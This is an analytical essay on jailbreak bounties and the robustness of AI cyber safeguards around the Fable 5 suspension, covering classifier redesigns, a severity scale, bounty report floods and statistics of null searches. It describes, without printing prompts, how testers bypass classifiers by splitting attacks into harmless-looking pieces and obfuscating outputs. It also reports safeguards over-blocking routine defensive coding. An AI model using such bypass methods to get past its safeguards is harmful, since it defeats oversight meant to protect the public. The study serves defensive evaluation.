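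The fallback to Opus 4.8 when the safeguards block Fable 5 may explain the misattributed outputs. The review is weaker evidence than the examination of the examples, because an evasion that fooled the classifiers might also escape a later search. Pliny's claim had no agreed task, pass mark or outside judge, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. A bounty settles most of those points in advance.

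The Amazon report had far greater consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted the model into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

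The company disagreed with the order. It argued that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

Anthropic then tested weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

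These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers had not reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The exploit demonstration is harder to call routine, because Anthropic's list of cyber uses, published after the suspension, classes exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. The government also had some reason for caution, because nobody could be sure three days after release that a narrow bypass would stay narrow. The UK institute had taken only about two days to extend a single-turn jailbreak to multi-step attacks.

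Some commentators blamed Amazon. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argued that the example showed less familiarity with AI's hacking abilities than a large technology company's security team should have. It expressed doubt that the concerns about Fable 5 were well founded, but said the affair raised a good question about how to assess such risks.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

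### The repair and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and an attacker whose prompt fails can vary it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still find the vulnerabilities in the report, because the filter only detects the request and redirects it. The request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the repair mainly changes which model answers.

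The repair also led to more mistaken blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the repair was worth making. Ceschin and colleagues had shown with a retrained malware detector how many false alarms such a repair can cause.

Before the repair, some security professionals had complained that the original safeguards blocked routine defensive work, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Days after Fable 5 returned, users began to report that it performed worse. paddo (2026) says in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group traced this within a day to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8; the model itself had not changed.

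### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

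An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
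| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it if a single output is severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the weakness will take a long time to repair. If the capability gain is zero, however, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

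Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

A scale of this kind is more useful to a defender than a count of bypasses, because Fable 5's safety margin is wide and many successful bypasses will only unblock harmless requests. But a level on the scale can go out of date quickly. It also depends on which other tools the assessor thinks to test, and a developer assessing its own model has a reason to look hard for weaker models that can do the same.

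The draft also supports Anthropic's side of the argument it had just had with the government. If the weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero and the finding would rate CJS-0, no matter how easily others could repeat it. Anthropic may well be right that capability gain should count most, but it wrote the rule after the event, and a government that wants early warning of weak safeguards might give more weight to how quickly someone bypassed them.

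Discoverability could also create a bad incentive if developers used the scale to set rewards. A technique scores zero on that axis if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and the maximum if it is posted online, so a researcher paid by level could earn more by publishing the technique before claiming the reward.

So far Anthropic has not tied the scale to payments. Along with the draft, it opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but the announcements mention no rewards, so the programme looks more like a reporting channel than a bounty. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to new findings. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also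 said it was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock.

### Why the bounty did not turn up Amazon's finding

Bounty participants may well have found something like Amazon's technique, but they would have had little reason to submit it, because a list of vulnerabilities did not complete any of the attack tasks. Anthropic had designed the bounty around the harms it feared most, which was a sensible use of a limited budget, but the government reacted to behaviour that Anthropic had not asked anyone to look for.

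The two jailbreaks from the public bounty both involved simpler tasks with legitimate uses, as did most of what Amazon's researchers obtained. ALICE had also reported uneven blocking of borderline requests. These results suggested that the safeguards were least reliable near the boundary between permitted and forbidden work. Anthropic could reasonably tolerate this, because failures there do little harm, but it had not prepared for someone outside the company to treat such a failure as an emergency.

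The other limits of the bounty probably mattered less. Amazon's researchers attacked Fable 5 itself, while most bounty participants attacked Opus 4.8, so the public bounty would have missed a weakness specific to Fable 5's probe. Participants also lacked the automation that some expert testers used, but better tools would not have led anyone to report a finding that did not count.

Offering a smaller reward for borderline findings might have given Anthropic earlier warning. It would also have brought in many low-value reports, because a wide safety margin blocks many harmless requests that people could then find ways to unblock. The HackerOne programme accepts such reports, and Anthropic can rank them using the severity scale.

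The bounty's main result still appeared to hold at the end of June, despite the suspension. Anthropic said then that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although expert testers were still trying.

### Later models

Anthropic has since put similar cyber safeguards on several newer models, with one important change in what they block. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, any user may have the model search source code for vulnerabilities, because this helps programmers fix their own software. Anthropic still blocks vulnerability searches in compiled programs, a capability attackers are more likely to need. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, has the same policy.

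Much of what Amazon reported in June may therefore no longer count as a bypass. In a test of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker worked on 24 files of code with known vulnerabilities. It got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, and Anthropic classes both as permitted. Anthropic's account does not specify whether Amazon's researchers also worked from source code. If they did, most of the behaviour that led to a 19-day suspension was permitted less than three months later. Bypass counts from June and September are not comparable, because the rules changed in between.

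The cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 describe tests by contractors and automated attackers, but no new bounty on the cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one task, using prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work elsewhere. It spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic rejected one of the 11 because the model had only found and patched a flaw. In the other 10, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked educational or defensive, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit only with help from a weaker model, which in three cases assembled it from harmless-looking parts that Fable 5.1 had produced.

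These four would probably not have counted under the rules of the June bounty, because the tested model had not done all the key intellectual work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results alone, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But splitting up a task is an obvious tactic for a real attacker. 10a Labs had found that the original safeguards' classifiers recognised an attack once enough of its pieces appeared together, and Trajectory Labs avoided this by keeping the pieces apart. Anthropic can look for this pattern afterwards, because it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

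An independent study also found that the cyber safeguards were strong. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Success rates on exploit development and ransomware were near zero for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and higher for Opus 4.8. Outside cybersecurity, the newer Fable 5.1 did worse. The two families of attack used on all three models succeeded on 8.19% of requests against Fable 5.1, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. For requests involving psychological manipulation, which a bounty limited to cyber tasks would not have covered, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 45.6%.

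Anthropic has also changed how it summarises its results. In June it reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In the cards for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it makes the weaker claim that there is no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to find and kept secret might therefore not count as critical. The contractors' results provide some of the missing information, since Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

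Mistaken blocks have become less frequent but still occur. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5, released later in September, a wider safety margin while working to reduce false positives. In November, Anthropic kept the division between a protected model for everyone and a less restricted one for approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

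The two versions differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them can show part of how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to hacking.

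## What happens after a bypass is reported

After Amazon's report, Anthropic had to choose a fix while the US government waited. The owner of any detector has the same work to do when a bypass is reported, usually with less publicity. Someone has to reproduce the result, decide whether it is new, choose a fix and check how the fix affects harmless inputs.

An evasion is harder to confirm than an ordinary software bug, and the fix is seldom quick. curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, is a useful comparison. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that seven maintainers shared the work and usually sent a first reply within an hour. They took from a few hours to several days to assess a report. If the flaw was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch together. Stenberg adds in his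 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

### Reproducing a result that varies

In Google's first year of paying for reports of flaws in generative AI products, its staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). Closely related models respond differently to the same input, and a flaw can vanish and return as developers adjust a model. Even if nothing has changed, a failed attempt to reproduce the flaw may mean that the staff made a mistake, that the report is wrong, or that the attack works about once in a hundred tries.

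If an attack works once in a hundred tries, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is only 39% after 50 tries, and it takes 299 tries to reach 95%. OpenAI requires reported agent hijacking attacks to work at least half the time, which saves its staff a lot of work because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

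Deciding whether a report is a duplicate is also hard. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and Brown and Jaycox could not find rules for telling jailbreaks apart that fit this policy, which was one reason Google left jailbreaks out of scope. For an ordinary bug, the maintainers can check whether one patch fixes the flaw in both reports. A detector's owner could similarly fix the first bypass and then replay the second, but would learn whether the second was a duplicate only after making the fix.

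In the first year of its bounty programme for generative AI products, Google received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to mitigate the problem, close to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole. This rate is one of the few published figures on what happens to such reports, and it suggests that AI flaws can sometimes be mitigated. But because the programme excluded jailbreaks, the figure mostly reflects other flaws. Google also did not say how many of the mitigations withstood further attacks.

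### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a researcher shows the owner of the mail filter how to reword phishing messages so that most get through. The owner could block the reported wording in minutes, which should disturb little legitimate mail, but a phisher can reword the message again. Retraining the filter on many reworded examples might catch the variations too, but it might also make the filter flag more legitimate mail, much as SECRET's malware detector flagged more harmless programs after retraining.

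A second detector could examine what the first one lets through, but this costs money and delays the mail. The owner could also limit access, for example by slowing down senders who submit many near-identical messages. This delays attackers but doesn't remove the weakness, and it doesn't stop a phisher who already has a working message.

### How Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers

Anthropic combined several of these remedies in the second generation of its weapons classifiers, published in January 2026. The first generation had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which Cunningham and colleagues call reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them back together. In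 an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals.

Both attacks worked largely because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, checks the answer together with the prompt. This cut the rate of serious bypasses by more than half but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

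To save compute, Anthropic added a lighter classifier in front of the existing one. It screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. A false alarm at the first stage led to a second check instead of a refusal, so Anthropic could make that stage very sensitive. The owner of the mail filter could do the same by using the 0.6 threshold only to select messages for a closer look. The second check would then process 293 messages a day instead of 10,000.

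In the final version, the first stage is a probe, like the one that later screened Fable 5's traffic. It applies a simple formula to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. During training, the developers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time so that a single high score would not get a whole answer flagged. They also gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would have learned to flag the harmless openings of conversations that later turned harmful.

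The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely, so pairing them improved the results less.

Anthropic had bounty participants attack each version, and again counted a bypass as high-risk if it passed more than five of the eight questions:

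| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk bypass took its finder 30 hours. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% it reported for the original classifiers.

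The saving in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, and even at that rate there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three redesigned systems together, which had eight high-risk bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Anthropic also changed the test questions, rewards and practice material for the last two systems, mostly in ways that should have helped the attackers.

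Anthropic's announcement says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the final version, but that depends on the definition. A footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper describes universal jailbreaks as strategies that work consistently on a majority of the questions in a field, and the one high-risk bypass got answers to at least six of eight. It falls short only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all of them. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, not this one.

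### Checking harmless requests again

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had published for the original system. The drop is only about a third when measured against the first-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final version also refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs.

These rates are not strictly comparable either. Anthropic measured the final version in a "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers scored a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. It measured the other systems in their first week of actual use. All the rates include correct refusals, so they slightly overstate the rate of mistaken refusals.

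An average over all traffic can also hide a higher rate of mistakes for some users. Most people would hardly notice one refusal in 2,000, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though they do not give the rate. A chemist who asks technical questions all day could meet far more refusals than the average implies. After a repair, the owner should measure false positives separately on the harmless inputs that most resemble the attack, which for the mail filter would be real password resets and invoices.

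### Does a repair stop the weakness or only the wording?

Critics of bounties for this kind of flaw object that a fix stops only the reported attack. OpenAI made much the same point in 2023 when it excluded model safety issues from its first bounty. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, it said that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brown and Jaycox suspect that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks.

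The objection is sound for narrow repairs. Blocking a phrase stops only that phrase, and the only published success rate for the classifier that Anthropic retrained after the Amazon report is for the technique in that report.

It is weaker against a redesign like the exchange classifier. Anthropic gave the new classifier the half of the conversation that would explain code words, rather than giving the old classifiers a longer list of them. This removed the reason a whole class of attacks had worked. Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts were never used in training. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so it had learned more than the wording of particular reports. However, those attacks were recordings, so their writers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

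Counts from 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for AI flaws, seem to support the same view. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many jailbreaks from the company's catalogue still worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN sells a scanner that runs such tests, so it gains if customers worry about old jailbreaks, but it credits Anthropic with real progress.

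The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the suspension in June interrupted the test. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, the number of tries per jailbreak or the standard for success. More importantly, a catalogue of known jailbreaks cannot settle the objection, because narrow repairs are good at blocking known attacks. The count would have fallen even if Anthropic had only trained on each published prompt. The 91 jailbreaks that still worked on Opus 4.8 suggest a more basic problem. Either Anthropic had not received them, had not stopped them, or did not consider the answers harmful enough to block.

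Fixes to ordinary software can be narrow too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who check each new curl fix for omissions and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. A maintainer can search ordinary code for copies of a mistake and correct each one, but nobody can search a trained model for every input it would misjudge, so the owner needs people to attack the repaired version. The person who found the original bypass would be a good choice, since they already know which variations they would try next.

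### A flood of reports

All this takes staff time, and many bounty programmes ran short of it in 2026 because AI had made reports so easy to write. The resulting programme changes concerned ordinary software bugs, but evasion reports will compete for the same staff.

curl was among the first to act. Its bounty had attracted reports describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and shaming them in public did not deter enough of the others. curl stopped paying on February 1.

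Others soon had the same trouble. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws found in open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March. The software company Nextcloud also suspended its bounty payments.

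In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that junk was no longer a problem at curl and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By October, according to his post *ignore the slop* (2026), every report involved AI in some way, and many included good demonstrations of the reported problem.

In *Bug bounty isn’t dead, but the old model is breaking*, Jackson, whose employer sells automated security testing, attributes the improvement to the end of payments. AI models also improved during those months, so ending payments may not have been the main cause.

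Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, and there were far more of them. curl received three or four reports a week in September 2025. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, as Stenberg wrote in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. For several days in October it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026.

Since October 26, the curl project has handled all but its most serious reports in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that ten days after this change, an Anthropic scanning service sent a single automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them of low severity.

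Large companies tried other remedies. From July 27, GitHub (2026) cut its public reward for a critical flaw to $10,000 and set up an invitation-only tier that pays $30,000 or more. Newcomers to the public programme can make up to four submissions while they build a record. Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once after a surge in unvalidated AI findings, according to Ticong (2026).

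On October 1, Google stopped accepting most reports on its open-source software until 2027, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that the freeze does not apply to flaws in Google's AI products, which go to a separate programme. Google may be complaining about reports similar to those Stenberg praised. Even in curl's good months, about five reports in six did not describe a vulnerability, though many of those identified a real bug.

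In November, by contrast, OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). It pays extra for high-quality reports, and its engineers use the company's own models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, which may be why it can encourage more reports. Its Safety Bug Bounty offered at most $7,500 at launch, according to a news report by Quinn.

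### What the flood means for evasion reports

Programmes now require proof that a flaw is real. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as preferring concise reports with little more than a "reproducer", a file or script that triggers the bug. One run is often enough to show a crash, but a reproducer for an evasion would have to run the attack many times and check that it still functions. A researcher may be unable to prepare one within the programme's traffic limits, so the owner would need to provide a test copy of the system.

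Requiring stricter proof would not reduce the volume of reports much, because a language model can produce any number of slightly different evasions that all work. Stenberg complains that curl already receives AI-generated reports about strange combinations of settings that do cause problems but that nobody is likely to use. An owner who pays for each evasion could expect similar reports.

Limits like Apple's might help here, since researchers who can submit only a few reports have reason to combine 50 variations into one report on the technique behind them. GitHub's rule for newcomers is riskier to copy, because a malware analyst with no record on a bounty platform may be the person a detector's owner needs to hear from, but would have only four chances to get a report accepted.

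curl's move to public handling would suit evasions badly. Stenberg accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but curl's fixes are usually quick. Retraining and retesting a detector can take much longer, and anyone could copy a published evasion in the meantime.

Automatic replay, which Sophos suggests, is more promising. A machine can run an attack 300 times overnight, which would settle most of the doubts Google's staff described. Automatic grading of whether a model's answer is dangerous is less reliable, as the grading errors in Anthropic's public challenge showed. Bounties on language models will therefore still need experts to read some answers.

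## What a failed search proves, and what rewards do to effort

An owner who has repaired a detector wants to know how much it can now withstand, and often the best evidence is a search that found nothing. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, has the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives if it exposes no bugs. The question is harder for bounties, because people decide how hard to search, partly based on the pay.

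### The rule of three

Suppose testers find bypasses at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when rT reaches about 3. An owner whose programme found nothing in *T* hours can therefore put a 95% upper limit of 3/T on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes the same rule for clinical trials. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/*n*, and the drug may still cause it.

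Anthropic's first classifier bounty ran for more than 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the rate of finds is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 20 attackers who each spent 50 hours would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The result is also compatible with a rate of zero. Anthropic would need 300,000 hours of searching without a find to lower the limit to one per 100,000 hours, which is about 150 people working full time for a year.

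Even these limits are too optimistic, because the rule makes assumptions that seldom hold for a bounty.

### Why most hours count for less

One tester can achieve in an hour what takes another many hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap between an experienced tester and random choice. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and the tester chose another 500 combinations of the same techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the tester's were universal, compared with 1.8% and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's combinations were therefore about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok, and about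 26 times as likely against Gemini.

If only a tenth of Anthropic's 3,000 hours came from people with that kind of judgement, the limit becomes one find per 100 expert hours. The UK institute quickly found a single-turn jailbreak of Fable 5 after a much longer public bounty on similar safeguards, which suggests that counting only expert hours can matter. Some hours also go into attacking the wrong target. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants in the first bounty had mostly attacked the weakest part of the system, which appeared to be the grading rather than the classifiers.

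The rate of finds also falls as a search goes on, because testers come across the easiest flaws first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, describes a model in which the failure rate after *t* hours of testing and repair is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times the testing then makes the system only ten times as reliable, however many flaws the testers remove. Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, summarises Anderson's earlier conclusion that many rare flaws favour the attacker, who needs only one, while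 the defender has to find them all.

Testers also repeat one another. If a hundred people try the same published jailbreak, the system's owner learns little more than if one person had tried it. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak. They look at which techniques each pair of successful attacks shares, and they count ten attacks that use identical techniques as one.

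Sometimes a system has no known attacks because almost nobody has looked for them. Anderson's example is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. They had been around for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed and made the technology largely ineffective.

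The target also changes when its owner repairs it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This is a bigger problem for detectors than for ordinary programs, because retraining can alter a detector's response to inputs that nobody meant to affect. If an owner adds up the hours spent searching five successive versions, the total includes evidence about four systems that are no longer in use.

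Finally, the rule assumes that the owner recognises a success. Timm and colleagues' automatic grader missed 58 of the 246 answers (24%) that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks. Their sample contained no genuine successes against its two most resistant models, so they could not measure the grader's miss rate on those models. A missed success would undermine a null result most on models like these.

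None of the 1,500 combinations that Timm and colleagues tested was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three at most about one in 500 would be. In money terms, they are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it applies to an attacker who has their tools and draws from the same pool. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which had defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. An attacker using those might spend far less.

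### When only a few people could succeed

If success depends on a rare ability, extra hours from the same people add little. Suppose one tester in 500 could defeat a classifier. The chance that none of Anthropic's 183 active participants could do it is (499/500)^183, or about 69%. Giving them another two months would not change that figure. Anthropic would need about 1,500 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one capable person.

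The figure of one in 500 is invented but plausible. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 participants produced one universal jailbreak and one borderline case. If 50,000 people attacked a product over its lifetime, a rate of one in 500 would mean about 100 could succeed, and any of them could post the method online.

How testers are selected can matter as much as how many take part. If good screening raised the share of capable testers to one in 50, the chance that a group of 183 contained none would fall to 2.5%. Poor screening could just as easily lower the share. An owner reporting a null result should therefore say how many people took part, how it chose them, and how long they worked.

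### Estimating what nobody has found

When a search does find flaws, the overlap between two groups of testers can indicate how many remain. Suppose group A finds 20 flaws and group B finds 15, including six that A also found. B found six of A's 20, or 30%. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 15 finds are also about 30% of the total, so the total is about 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The groups have found 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain.

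Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked proofs, software researchers since Eick and colleagues have used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. The paper gives a version of the formula that adjusts for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where the groups find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share *m*. This version gives an estimate of 47 flaws in the example. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. The simple version would have given about 100 with three shared flaws and 30 with ten.

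The method assumes that the groups work independently. The estimate is too high if they divide the techniques between them, because they then share fewer finds, and too low if they share more because both start from the same well-known tricks. Differences in difficulty also make it too low, because both groups find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Such differences exist even among ordinary bugs. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that different people rediscover severe vulnerabilities more often than minor ones.

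As in triage, the harder problem for detectors is deciding when two bypasses are the same. If the owner counts every distinct text as a flaw, two groups will hardly ever find the same one, and the estimated number of remaining flaws will approach infinity. If the owner sorts the same reports into a few broad families, such as codes and role-play, both groups will probably have found nearly all of them, and the estimate will be close to zero. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how the owner sorts the reports. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that the number is finite in any useful sense even for ordinary software, and recommends investing in fast repair and resilient systems instead.

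A more modest goal is to estimate how likely the next successful submission is to use a new technique. If 30 of 200 successful submissions each used a technique that none of the others used, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tested this calculation on simulated populations of bugs where the true probability was known. On average the estimate was slightly too high at every sample size, so it errs on the side of caution.

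It still depends on how the owner defines a technique, and it only predicts what similar testers would find. *STADS* (2018), which applies the idea to fuzzing, suggests a way to use it even when nobody has succeeded. A fuzzer that has not yet crashed a program may still be discovering new paths through its code, and the rate of those discoveries shows how much remains unexplored. The owner of a classifier could similarly track new techniques that get one or two answers. If testers were still finding these when the bounty closed, the search was probably unfinished.

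### How rewards change effort

How long and how well researchers search depends partly on the reward. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bounty as a race between researchers, who report a flaw, and criminals, who exploit it. Each decides how hard to search by weighing the effort against the chance of finding the flaw first. A researcher who wins gains the bounty and some reputation. In this model, a higher bounty makes researchers search harder, so they beat criminals to more flaws.

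The race model fits detectors imperfectly because it assumes that the first report closes the flaw to everyone else, and that the vendor notices and fixes any flaw a criminal exploits. A criminal who gets malware past a filter may go unnoticed for months, and a repair that stops one variation may leave others working. A bounty on a detector therefore protects its owner less than the model suggests. The model also treats reputation as part of the reward, so a researcher whom the AI companies' confidentiality rules bar from ever discussing a finding needs more money to make the search worthwhile.

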